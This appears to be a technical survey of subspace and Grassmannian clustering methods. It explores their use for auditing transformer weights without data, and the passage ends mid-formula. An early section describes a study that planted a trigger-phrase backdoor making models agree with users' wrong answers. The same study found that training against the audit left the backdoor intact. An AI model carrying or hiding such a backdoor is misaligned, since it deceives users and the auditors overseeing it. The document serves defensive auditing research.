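# Grassmannian subspace clustering for auditing neural network weights without data

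## Auditing a model from its weights alone

A weight-only, or data-free, audit examines a neural network's parameters without running the network on inputs. Subspace clustering methods, developed largely for computer vision, group vectors by the low-dimensional subspaces they lie near. Related methods group whole subspaces, treating each as a point in a space called the Grassmannian. Applied to a trained network's weights, either approach might recover the functional components, which are parts such as groups of neurons, attention heads or directions that each do one identifiable job. Nobody appears to have published an audit that applies the whole procedure to a language model's weights. The closest work measures how similar attention heads are as points on the Grassmannian, so much of the case for the method is inferred from theorems and related experiments.

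Suppose an auditor receives a fine-tuned checkpoint, the saved weights of a public language model that somebody has trained further, without the training data. The auditor does not know which prompts would bring out bad behaviour, and may prefer not to run the model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, creates a small version of this situation by fine-tuning small open models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. One training example in eight instead opens with a set phrase, in one case "Quartz ledger:", and has a target answer that agrees with whatever the user suggested. This trains a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, into the model, and the phrase is its trigger, the input that switches the behaviour on. Without the trigger, the model still answers about 88% of test questions correctly, and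 there is no sign of the phrase in its ordinary output.

Blind guessing is not a practical way to find the trigger phrase, which is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model works with). With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are nearly six quintillion four-token phrases to try. But the auditor also has the base model, and subtracting its weights from the suspect's shows how fine-tuning changed each matrix. Khilar ranks every token by how strongly this weight difference in the early layers acts on it, compared with clean fine-tunes. For ordinary backdoors, a piece of the trigger ranks first. The method does run the trusted base model, but this seems a fair relaxation of the rule, since the danger lies in running the suspect.

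Auditors usually test a model's behaviour, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard measures such as red-teaming are not robust to failures like deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under training while pursuing something else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's parameters and nonlinearities together implement its mechanisms. These mechanisms act on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on a given input. Most interpretability research has studied activations, so its findings depend on the prompts that produced them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares working from the parameters to turning a compiled program back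 into readable source code.

An auditor who reads only weights can see what a component would do to any vector that reached it, but not which vectors occur in use, or how often. A pattern in the weights may also accompany a behaviour without producing it. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. An attacker who knows what the auditor computes can also train against it, and in Khilar's experiments this did not weaken the backdoor. The auditor can realistically hope for a short list of components that look odd or seem to belong together, for somebody to examine by other means.

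### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the architecture through its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a matrix and writes by adding its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

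Because the residual stream is linear, one can rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. (This ignores the normalisation step before each layer, which neighbouring weights can absorb up to a scaling factor.) The stream is therefore said to have no privileged basis. Individual coordinates carry no meaning on their own, so an auditor needs measurements that stay the same after such a rotation, such as the angles between subspaces.

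The first half of each layer holds attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. Let x be the stream at the current token and y the stream at that token or an earlier one. Q and K determine how much the head takes from each token. The head scores each y by the dot product of Qx and Ky, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. V and O determine what information the head moves, because it adds the weighted sum of the vectors OVy to x.

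*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, for most of its measurements. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each attention head works in 64. Each head's Q, K and V are 64-by-768 matrices, and its O is 768 by 64. The rows of Q span a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and any part of a stream vector x perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on Qx. The same is true of K and V. The columns of O span the subspace that the head can write to. The model has 144 heads with four subspaces each, or 576 subspaces in total.

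The second half of a layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its output is a sum over neurons, a form that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets out with the biases left aside:

output = Σᵢ σ(x · aᵢ) bᵢ

Here aᵢ is neuron i's input vector, the direction it responds to; σ is a nonlinear function; and bᵢ is the output vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. A gated neuron takes the dot product of each input vector with the stream, applies σ to one of the results, and scales the output vector by the product of the two. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) treats the two input vectors as "readers" of the stream and the output vector as the "writer".

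In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) sorted the neurons of 12 models into six classes without any data, using only the cosines among each neuron's three weight vectors. Neurons that add back the direction they detect dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend towards neurons that remove it. The method could not have discovered a new class, because the researchers defined all six in advance, with a cosine of 0.5 as the cutoff.

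### Measuring how two subspaces overlap

A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that passes through the origin. An orthonormal basis for it is a set of perpendicular unit vectors whose linear combinations make up the whole subspace. Every subspace of two or more dimensions has infinitely many such bases, because rotating the basis vectors within the subspace gives another one. But each subspace has only one projector, the matrix that maps any vector perpendicularly onto it. If the columns of A are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the projector is AAᵀ.

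The columns of a trained weight matrix are not usually orthonormal, but the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives an orthonormal basis for their span. It factors a matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal, with non-negative entries, called singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The columns of U that correspond to nonzero singular values form this basis.

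The Grassmannian is the space whose points are all the subspaces of a fixed dimension inside a larger vector space. In *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook*, Bendokat, Zimmermann and Absil (2020) write Gr(n, p) for the Grassmannian of p-dimensional subspaces of n-dimensional space, which has dimension p(n − p). For example, the lines through the origin in three-dimensional space form Gr(3, 1), which is two-dimensional. The head subspaces of GPT-2 small are points of Gr(768, 64), which has 45,056 dimensions, so 576 points cover it very sparsely.

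Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) defines the first principal angle as the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In practice, if A and B hold orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are computed as the singular values of AᵀB. The number of angles equal to zero is the dimension of the intersection (*Greedy Feature Selection for Subspace Clustering*, 2013).

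Two summary numbers come from these angles. For two m-dimensional subspaces with principal angles θ₁ to θₘ:

projection kernel = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ

affinity = √(projection kernel / m)

The projection kernel ranges from 0 to m. Affinity ranges from 0, when the subspaces are orthogonal, to 1, when they coincide or one contains the other.

For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, √3/2). The planes share the first axis. The four dot products between the bases are 1, 0, 0 and ½, so AᵀB is diagonal with singular values 1 and ½, and the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The projection kernel is 1 + ¼ = 1.25, and the affinity is √0.625, about 0.79. Rotating the second basis by 45 degrees within its plane changes the squared dot products to ½, ½, ⅛ and ⅛, but they still add up to 1.25. Their sum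 equals the projection kernel for any choice of orthonormal bases.

The formula for principal angles requires orthonormal bases. *Grassmannian Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports angles of 0 and about 85 degrees between two planes, but the two vectors it lists for the first plane have a dot product of ½, so they are not perpendicular. With an orthonormal basis for the same plane, the second angle is 60 degrees. An audit that used raw weight columns in the formula would make the same mistake in every comparison.

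The first angle alone is not very informative. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so their first angle is always 0. The affinity still distinguishes pairs of planes, but it never falls below 0.71, the value for planes at right angles, because the shared line counts in full. In high dimensions, random subspaces also overlap somewhat. The squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in 768 dimensions averages 1/768, and two 64-dimensional subspaces have 64 × 64 pairs of basis vectors, so random subspaces have an average projection kernel of about 5.3 out of 64. That corresponds to an affinity of about 0.29, so two heads with that score overlap no more than expected by chance.

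Papers also scale these quantities differently. The earlier *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (2011) defines affinity as the square root of the projection kernel, without dividing by m. The two planes in the example would therefore score 1.12 under that definition and 0.79 under the later one.

Reducing a matrix to its span also discards magnitudes, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as one that dominates its output. Yamagiwa and colleagues want this equal weighting because a few strong directions can dominate an older score that keeps magnitudes. For an auditor looking for a small malicious change, equal weighting could help by giving a faint direction full weight, or hurt by giving noise the same weight.

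### Two tasks that share a name

"Subspace clustering" ordinarily means sorting vectors. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues give the example of gene expression measured in many cancer cell lines, where the samples are unlabelled and each tumour type may have its own low-dimensional subspace. The number, dimensions and positions of the subspaces are unknown. The input is a set of points, and the output is a label for each point and an estimate of each subspace.

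Grouping whole subspaces is a different problem, in which the subspaces are given and the task is to find which of them belong together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Localized LRR on Grassmann Manifolds*, call it "clustering subspaces" to distinguish the two problems. Their simplest case is sorting lines through the origin by rough direction. In their applications, they represent a video clip or a set of pictures as a single subspace by stacking the images as columns of a matrix, taking its SVD and keeping the first p columns of U. Grouping such subspaces calls for a distance on the Grassmannian. A common choice is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles, which equals √(m − projection kernel) and is 0.87 for the two planes above. *A Granular Grassmannian Clustering Framework via the Schubert Variety of Best Fit* (2025) describes a recent method of this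 kind, which assigns each subspace to the nearest of several prototypes, recomputes each prototype from its members, and repeats.

Both tasks have a counterpart inside a transformer. The first is sorting MLP neurons into subspaces, where each neuron supplies a single vector and each layer has thousands of them. The second is grouping attention heads, each of which already supplies a subspace. A guarantee that an algorithm sorts vectors correctly does not extend to grouping heads, and success with heads would not show that neurons can be sorted.

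### Superposition and the claim to test

Researchers have good reason to think that a network does not give every job its own separate directions, which makes both tasks harder. Superposition is a network's use of more features than it has dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. A feature here is some property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another, with some crosstalk whenever two features are active at once. The crosstalk does little harm if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Unrelated components may therefore overlap only for lack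 of room, and some connections between features, known as interference weights, serve no useful computation. Sharkey and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis, which may turn out to be useful without being fundamentally right.

The testable hypothesis is that groups found in weight geometry match groups defined by function. Testing it requires functional labels that do not come from the geometry. Researchers can run a model on a narrow task and classify its attention heads by what they do there, which is the source of the labels in Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison. They can also plant a component, such as a backdoor, and check whether the clustering isolates it. The match must be better than chance and must not be explained by something simpler, such as heads in the same layer resembling one another regardless of function.

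What counts as a match between clusters and functions is also unclear. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions, and clustering does only the first. They also review evidence that single neurons and heads often serve several purposes. If so, any method that assigns each head to exactly one group will misclassify some of them. A partial match, such as most heads of one functional class falling into one cluster, would still help an auditor. But from the weights alone, it could look the same as a tidy clustering that corresponds to no function and is therefore useless.

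## Subspace clustering as developed for computer vision

Researchers test most subspace clustering algorithms on two problems from computer vision, and in both, physics explains why the data lie near subspaces. The first is motion segmentation. Several rigid objects move in a video, software tracks points on them, and the task is to sort the points by object. A point's trajectory is a vector of 2F numbers, its horizontal and vertical positions in F frames. If one ignores perspective, the point's position in a given frame is a linear function of (X, Y, Z, 1), where X, Y and Z are its coordinates on the object. That function changes from frame to frame as the object moves, but it is the same for every point on the object. Stacking the functions' coefficients for all frames gives a matrix with 2F rows and 4 columns, whose column span contains every trajectory from that object. In a 30-frame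 video, each object's trajectories are therefore 60-dimensional vectors that lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions.

The second problem is sorting photographs of faces by person. If a face reflects light like a matte surface and holds one pose, its images under all possible lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, checked both predictions with the SVD. The singular values of one object's trajectories are nearly zero after the fourth. For one person's photographs, the curve of singular values has a knee at about the ninth and then declines slowly, because shadows and shiny patches violate the matte assumption.

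Standard clustering methods such as K-means, which groups points around common centres, do badly on such data. A bright and a dim copy of a photograph lie on one line through the origin but may be far apart. Images of two people under the same lamp can be more alike, pixel by pixel, than images of one person under two different lamps. Elhamifar and Vidal found that a fairly large share of face images had near neighbours that showed somebody else.

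### Fitting the subspaces directly

K-subspaces adapts K-means by replacing each centre with a subspace. For vectors xᵢ and K subspaces with orthonormal bases U₁ to U_K, its objective is:

minimise Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − UₖUₖᵀxᵢ‖²

The matrix UₖUₖᵀ projects onto subspace k, so each term is the squared distance from a vector to its nearest subspace. The algorithm starts from K guessed subspaces and assigns every vector to the nearest. It then refits each subspace by taking the SVD of its assigned vectors and keeping the first d columns of U. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance, so the algorithm converges, though often to a poor clustering if the initial guess was poor.

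The user must also supply K and d. The objective can't be used to choose them because it always falls as either one grows, and it reaches zero once a subspace fills the whole space. In *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent on the Grassmannian for Robust Low-Rank Subspace Recovery*, He and Zhang (2014) sum distances instead of squared distances, which reduces the influence of outliers. Their method moves each subspace across the Grassmannian in small steps, one vector at a time, but it still needs good starting subspaces.

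### Building a graph

Three other algorithms avoid the initial guess by building a graph. Each vector is a node, and a heavy edge between two nodes suggests that their vectors share a subspace. The algorithms differ in how they compute the edge weights.

Sparse subspace clustering, which Elhamifar and Vidal introduced, writes each vector as a combination of the others. A vector in a d-dimensional subspace needs only d companions from that subspace, while a combination that draws on other subspaces generally needs more. The combination with the fewest terms should therefore pick out companions. Finding it is intractable in general, so the algorithm minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, written ‖c‖₁, which tends to favour combinations with few terms:

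minimise ‖cᵢ‖₁ subject to xᵢ = Xcᵢ and cᵢᵢ = 0

The columns of X are the vectors, and the second condition stops a vector from representing itself. The algorithm solves this problem once per vector, then divides each list of coefficients by its largest absolute value. It gives the edge between vectors i and j the weight |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|. For noisy data, a penalty on the error replaces the exact equation.

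Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation*, solve for all the coefficients at once. In its noise-free form, with the data themselves as the dictionary, their method is:

minimise ‖Z‖∗ subject to X = XZ

The nuclear norm ‖Z‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of Z. It replaces the rank, the number of nonzero singular values, which is much harder to minimise. A vector may represent itself here, but if every vector used only itself, Z would be the identity matrix, which has the highest possible rank. The noise-free problem has the explicit solution Z = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors of X with nonzero singular values. The edge weights again come from the absolute values of the coefficients.

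*Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (Heckel and Bölcskei, 2013) scales every vector to unit length and links it to the q others with the largest absolute dot products, which are its nearest neighbours by angle, ignoring sign. A link across an angle of θ radians gets the weight exp(−2θ), and if two vectors each select the other, the two weights are added. Thresholding-based clustering has no objective to minimise and takes far less computation than sparse subspace clustering, which solves an optimisation problem for every vector, each with as many unknowns as there are vectors.

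If q is too small, the vectors of one subspace may split into several disconnected groups, and if it is too large, vectors have to link to other subspaces. When Heckel and Bölcskei knew the number of subspaces, they set q to a twentieth of the number of vectors in each, with a minimum of three.

### From the graph to clusters

All three algorithms finish with spectral clustering, which divides a graph into groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. Let W be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix holding each node's total edge weight. The normalised Laplacian of the graph is:

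L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. To find K clusters, the algorithm takes the eigenvectors for the K smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a new matrix. Each row of that matrix corresponds to one of the original vectors. The algorithm scales the rows to unit length and runs K-means on them. If the graph consists of exactly K pieces, all the rows from one piece are identical, so K-means can easily separate the pieces.

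Real data usually produce a few weak edges between subspaces, which turn some of the zero eigenvalues into small positive numbers. A common rule therefore sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and sets K to the number that come before the largest gap. Elhamifar and Vidal considered this estimate too unreliable on noisy data, and gave every algorithm in their comparisons the true number of clusters. None of the three graph methods needs the subspace dimensions in advance. After clustering, an SVD of each cluster estimates its subspace.

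### A worked example

Take two planes in three dimensions, one containing the first and second axes and the other the first and third. They meet along the first axis. Each plane has three unit vectors, at 60, 90 and 120 degrees from that axis:

a₁ = (0.5, 0.87, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (−0.5, 0.87, 0)

b₁ = (0.5, 0, 0.87), b₂ = (0, 0, 1), b₃ = (−0.5, 0, 0.87)

The absolute dot products for the first plane are as follows, and those for the second mirror them.

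| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | – | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a₂ | 0.87 | – | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.50 | 0.87 | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With q = 2, every vector links to the other two in its own plane. An angle of 30 degrees gives a weight of 0.35, and an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.12. Adding the two directions doubles these to 0.70 and 0.25. The graph consists of two separate triangles, and its Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.26, 1.26, 1.74 and 1.74. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the rule correctly finds two clusters. With q = 3, each vector would also have to link to one in the other plane, because its own plane contains only two others, but the weight of that link would be at most 0.07 in each direction.

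If we add a seventh vector to the first plane, 10 degrees from the shared axis, its nearest neighbour is a₁, with a dot product of 0.64. But b₁ and b₃ tie for second at 0.49, ahead of a₃ at 0.34, so one of the new vector's two links goes to the wrong plane and joins the two triangles. The second eigenvalue rises to about 0.05, while the third is about 0.71. The largest gap is still after the second, and spectral clustering still puts the new vector in the right group.

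Sparse subspace clustering makes an error on the original six vectors when it builds the graph. Within its own plane, a₁ equals 1.73a₂ − a₃, and the absolute coefficients sum to 2.73. But a₁ also equals 0.87a₂ + 0.5b₁ − 0.5b₃, where they sum to only 1.87. The algorithm minimises this sum, not the number of terms, so it links a₁ to vectors in the wrong plane. Adding a vector at 30 degrees in each plane fixes this for a₁, which then lies midway between two vectors in its own plane. Its coefficient on each is 0.58, for a total of 1.15, and no combination that uses the other plane has a smaller total.

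Low-rank representation also has trouble separating the six vectors by plane. The coefficient linking a₁ to a₂ is 0.35 in absolute value, but those linking it to b₁ and b₃ are 0.25, and the one linking it to a₃ is only 0.05. The example favors thresholding, though, because the six vectors are far from the line where the planes meet.

### Error rates on videos and faces

The usual test for motion segmentation is Hopkins 155, a set of 155 videos, 120 with two motions and 35 with three. Each video is a separate clustering task with between 39 and 550 trajectories, according to *Robust subspace clustering by Cauchy loss function* (2019). Researchers measure the share of trajectories assigned to the wrong cluster, after matching clusters to true motions in the way that gives the fewest errors.

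Elhamifar and Vidal's sparse method misplaced an average of 1.5% of trajectories in videos with two motions and 4.4% in those with three. Its overall average was 2.2%, and it made no errors in at least half the videos. Low-rank representation misplaced 5.4% on average, or 2.6% with an extra processing step that its authors' code applied to the coefficients. The subspaces in these videos are close together, with the smallest principal angle between two motions always under 10 degrees. However, the data are very clean, and *Convex Sparse Spectral Clustering* (2015) also describes the noise in Hopkins 155 as small.

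Face images are harder to cluster. The Extended Yale B dataset has 2,414 photographs of 38 people, with about 64 of each person under different lighting. Elhamifar and Vidal shrank the images to 48 by 42 pixels, so that each became a vector of 2,016 numbers, and clustered the images of two to ten people at a time. Heckel and Bölcskei later ran thresholding on the same selections. The table gives the average percentage of images put in the wrong cluster.

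| Method | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 1.9 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Low-rank representation | 9.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| Low-rank representation with the extra step | 2.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 |
| Thresholding | 12.4 | 29.2 | 39.8 |
| Thresholding on preprocessed images | 8.1 | 10.1 | 17.9 |

The preprocessing in the last row removes the two strongest directions from the whole collection of images, which makes the people easier to tell apart. This preprocessing and the extra step for low-rank representation each change the results about as much as switching algorithms does. Elhamifar and Vidal also found a bug in the published low-rank code's error-rate function, so their figures for that method differ from the originals.

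The ten-person averages come from only three runs, because the experiment divided the 38 people into fixed groups and only three had ten members. The sparse method had a median error of 5.6% and a mean of 10.9%, so it must have misplaced more than a fifth of the images in at least one run.

Shadows and highlights seem to cause most of the errors. When Elhamifar and Vidal removed these from each person's photographs separately, the sparse method's error fell below 1% even for ten people, but this requires knowing in advance who is in each picture. Applying the same cleaning to the mixed collection gave an error of 11.5%, slightly worse than no cleaning. They suggest that cleaning the images together pulls them towards a common subspace and so reduces the angles between different people's subspaces.

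Thresholding does better on handwritten digits, where Heckel and Bölcskei found that it beat the sparse method once there were more than about 80 images of each digit. With fewer images the sparse method did better, even though its graph had more links between different digits. A graph with fewer links between groups can still produce worse clusters, because it may also have too few links within each group.

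### Grouping whole subspaces

When the items to group are themselves subspaces, the algorithms need some changes, because one cannot add two points of the Grassmannian or multiply them by a number. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernelized LRR on Grassmann Manifolds for Subspace Clustering*, get round this by replacing each subspace with its projector XᵢXᵢᵀ, an ordinary symmetric matrix that one can add and scale. The distance between two m-dimensional subspaces becomes:

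‖X₁X₁ᵀ − X₂X₂ᵀ‖ = √(2m − 2 × projection kernel)

Here the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is √2 times the one based on the sines of the principal angles, so it ranks pairs of subspaces identically. Low-rank representation then carries over directly, with each projector approximated by a combination of all of them:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖XᵢXᵢᵀ − Σⱼ zⱼᵢ XⱼXⱼᵀ‖² + λ‖Z‖∗

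λ sets the balance between accuracy and low rank. The projectors can be very large, but the solution depends only on the matrix of projection kernels between all pairs of subspaces. To get Z, one finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of that matrix, replaces each eigenvalue σ with 1 − λ/σ (or with 0 if σ is below λ), and recombines the new eigenvalues with the same eigenvectors. This formula needs the ½ that the published objective leaves out. A spectral method then splits the graph into clusters, whose number the user chooses.

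Wang and colleagues tested this on faces from Extended Yale B. They made ten sets of photographs of each of the 38 people and reduced each set to a four-dimensional subspace. The method correctly grouped 62% of the 380 subspaces when each set had four photographs, and 89% when it had eight. Ordinary sparse and low-rank clustering correctly grouped only 28% to 35%, but the comparison was weak because their input for each set was a single vector of stacked images.

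Accuracy fell on more varied material. On Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs, it dropped from 87% with ten categories to 59% with fifty, and on ten categories from the larger ImageNet collection it was 31%. The method also sorted 253 clips of motorway traffic into light, medium and heavy with 81% accuracy. Since 164 of the clips showed light traffic, putting all 253 clips in one cluster would have scored 65%, and several competing methods scored lower.

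Another approach works with directions of travel on the Grassmannian instead of projectors. From any one subspace, the logarithm map turns every other subspace into an arrow giving the direction and distance to it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Low Rank Representation on Grassmann Manifolds*, look for weights that make these arrows nearly cancel:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Logᵢ(Xⱼ)‖² + λ‖W‖∗ subject to Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for every i

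They made 400 ten-dimensional subspaces, each from 20 images of the same handwritten digit, and grouped 98% of them correctly. Simpler clustering on the Grassmannian reached only 47% with K-means and 39% with a spectral method. The same spectral method scored 87% when applied to compressed versions of the stacked images, without using subspaces. Representing items as subspaces does not help by itself, and much depends on how the algorithm compares them.

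The method in *A Granular Grassmannian Clustering Framework via the Schubert Variety of Best Fit* follows the pattern of K-means but has an unusual kind of prototype. An average subspace has to resemble the members of its cluster in all their dimensions. Here the prototype K only has to come close to sharing one direction with each member:

minimise Σᵢ sin²θ₁(Xᵢ, K)

θ₁ is the first principal angle. (The subspaces that meet a given one in at least some fixed number of dimensions form a Schubert variety, hence the name.) Different members may share different directions with the prototype. This could suit subspaces that have little in common overall, but it discards every angle except the first. As with two planes in three dimensions, the distance is always zero if the dimensions of K and a member add up to more than the dimension of the surrounding space.

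The method was tested on artificial subspaces, handwritten digits, satellite-style images with 200 colour bands, and video clips of human actions. Performance was measured by purity, the share of items whose label matches the most common one in their cluster. The method scored higher than two kinds of average subspace on the artificial data and the multi-band images, while on the digits all three came close to perfect as the number of prototypes grew. Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and is perfect when every item has its own cluster. Some tests used up to 20 prototypes for four classes. The user chooses both the number of prototypes and their dimension.

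### Why these data suited the method

In the vision problems, researchers knew roughly what dimension to expect before clustering. Geometry limits a rigid motion to four dimensions, and the physics of light suggests about nine for a face. They could set parameters to match and use an SVD to check whether the data followed the theory. No comparable law gives the dimension of a functional component in a neural network.

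Each subspace also had many vectors per dimension. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues call this ratio the sampling density and point out that no algorithm can identify a subspace correctly when the density is below one, because the vectors do not cover all its directions. In Extended Yale B, 64 photographs for nine dimensions give a density of about seven. The Hopkins videos with two motions have 266 trajectories on average, or about 33 per dimension if the trajectories are split equally between the motions. The tasks also involved separating only two or three motions, or at most ten faces, at once.

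Finally, the datasets came with a label for every trajectory and photograph. Researchers used these labels to compute error rates, but also to set the number of clusters and, in the Grassmannian tests on faces and digits, to build each subspace from images of a single person or digit. Labels also make it possible to judge an algorithm's settings, and suitable settings varied widely. For low-rank representation, Elhamifar and Vidal set the parameter that weighs errors against rank to 4 for motion and 0.18 for faces. Their own method was less sensitive on the videos, where its error stayed below 2.5% over a wide range of settings, but they needed the true motions to establish this.

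## Which parts of a network's weights can be clustered

An auditor first has to decide which pieces of a network's large weight matrices to treat as separate items. This choice is obvious for a collection of faces, where each photograph becomes a single vector. The four main candidates for weights are listed here, with how many of each GPT-2 small has.

| Item | Number | What the members of a cluster would share |
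|---|---|---|
| Input or output vector of an MLP neuron | 3,072 of each per layer | A few stream directions that the neurons respond to or write to |
| Query, key, value or output subspace of an attention head | 144 of each | Most of the directions that the heads read from or write to |
| Singular vectors of a head's value-output map | 9,216 pairs | A channel that parts of several heads use |
| Weight difference | One per fine-tuned model | Similar training data, or a similar change in behaviour |

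Clustering weight differences would sort whole models into families, while the other options divide up a single model.

Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. A change to the weights that doesn't change the function is called a parameter symmetry. If a symmetry can move an item from one cluster to another, the clusters partly reflect arbitrary details of how the model stores its weights. Someone could then also mislead an auditor by rearranging the clusters without affecting the model's behaviour.

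### Attention heads as subspaces

A head's score for stream vectors x and y, the dot product of Qx and Ky, equals xᵀQᵀKy. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix M, and replace Q with MQ and K with M⁻ᵀK, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. The score becomes:

xᵀQᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀKy = xᵀQᵀKy

For example, M can double the first row of Q and halve the first row of K. A more general M can change every row, but the new rows are combinations of the old ones, and because M is invertible, they span the same subspace. Similarly, replacing V with NV and O with ON⁻¹ preserves the product OV and the subspaces that the head reads its values from and writes to.

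*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer. The theorem requires all the matrices to have full rank and no two heads to have the same QᵀK, which is true of almost all weight settings. Two such layers that compute the same function must therefore have the same collection of head subspaces. A point on the Grassmannian is a natural description of a head's query, key, value or output side because no symmetry alters it.

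The redundancy is a small part of the model. Each head has one free choice of M and one of N, with 4,096 entries each, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 1.18 million free entries in total. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang) reports a similar figure, over 1.1 million, for a model with 110 million parameters. It also reports that applying valid symmetries to GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters left their outputs unchanged to machine precision. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) gives the redundancy as 1/(2H) of the attention weights in a layer with H heads, which is about 4% for 12 heads.

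### What the subspaces leave out

Suppose we multiply a head's output matrix O by −1 and change nothing else. The columns of O still span the same subspace, and V is unchanged, so every principal angle between the old and new subspaces is zero and the affinity is 1. But the head now subtracts what it used to add. If it used to copy a word's direction into the stream, making the model more likely to repeat that word, it now makes repetition less likely. Trained models do contain heads that suppress copying, and Yamagiwa and colleagues mention one in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small.

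Changing the sign of Q alone does similar damage, because the head then attends most to the tokens it used to attend to least. (Changing both Q and K has no effect, since the signs cancel.)

Counting degrees of freedom shows how much room there is for such differences. V and O contain 98,304 numbers between them. The free choice of N accounts for 4,096, so the value-output map OV has 94,208 degrees of freedom. The read and write subspaces each fix 45,056 of these, the dimension of the Grassmannian, or 90,112 together. The remaining 4,096 determine how one subspace maps to the other. If W and U are matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases of the read and write subspaces, then:

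OV = UCWᵀ

Given the subspaces, C can be any invertible 64-by-64 matrix. It determines which write direction each read direction maps to, how strongly, and with which sign.

The subspaces therefore fix about 96% of the head's degrees of freedom, but not necessarily 96% of what matters about it. Two heads with identical subspaces could move the same information to different places, or have opposite effects. Heads whose subspaces cluster together would work with similar parts of the stream, but might not do the same job.

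### Position, shared keys and normalisation

Unlike GPT-2, many current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits the coordinates of each query and key vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The rotation comes between Q and K in the score, so M and M⁻ᵀ no longer cancel unless M commutes with every rotation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that such an M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. A head with 64 coordinates then has 64 free numbers on the query-key side instead of 4,096, while the value-output side does not change.

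With RoPE, the allowed changes still preserve the query and key subspaces, but the subspaces omit more of what the head does. Of the 98,304 numbers in Q and K, 98,240 now affect the function. The subspaces fix only 90,112, leaving 8,128 undetermined, about twice as many as without RoPE. An auditor could recover some of the missing information by describing Q as 32 separate planes, each spanned by one pair of rows, because the allowed changes never move a row out of its pair's plane.

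At least some of the omitted information seems to bear on function. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's scores can depend on the distance Δ between two tokens:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖QᵀR(Δ)K − QᵀK‖² / ‖QᵀK‖²

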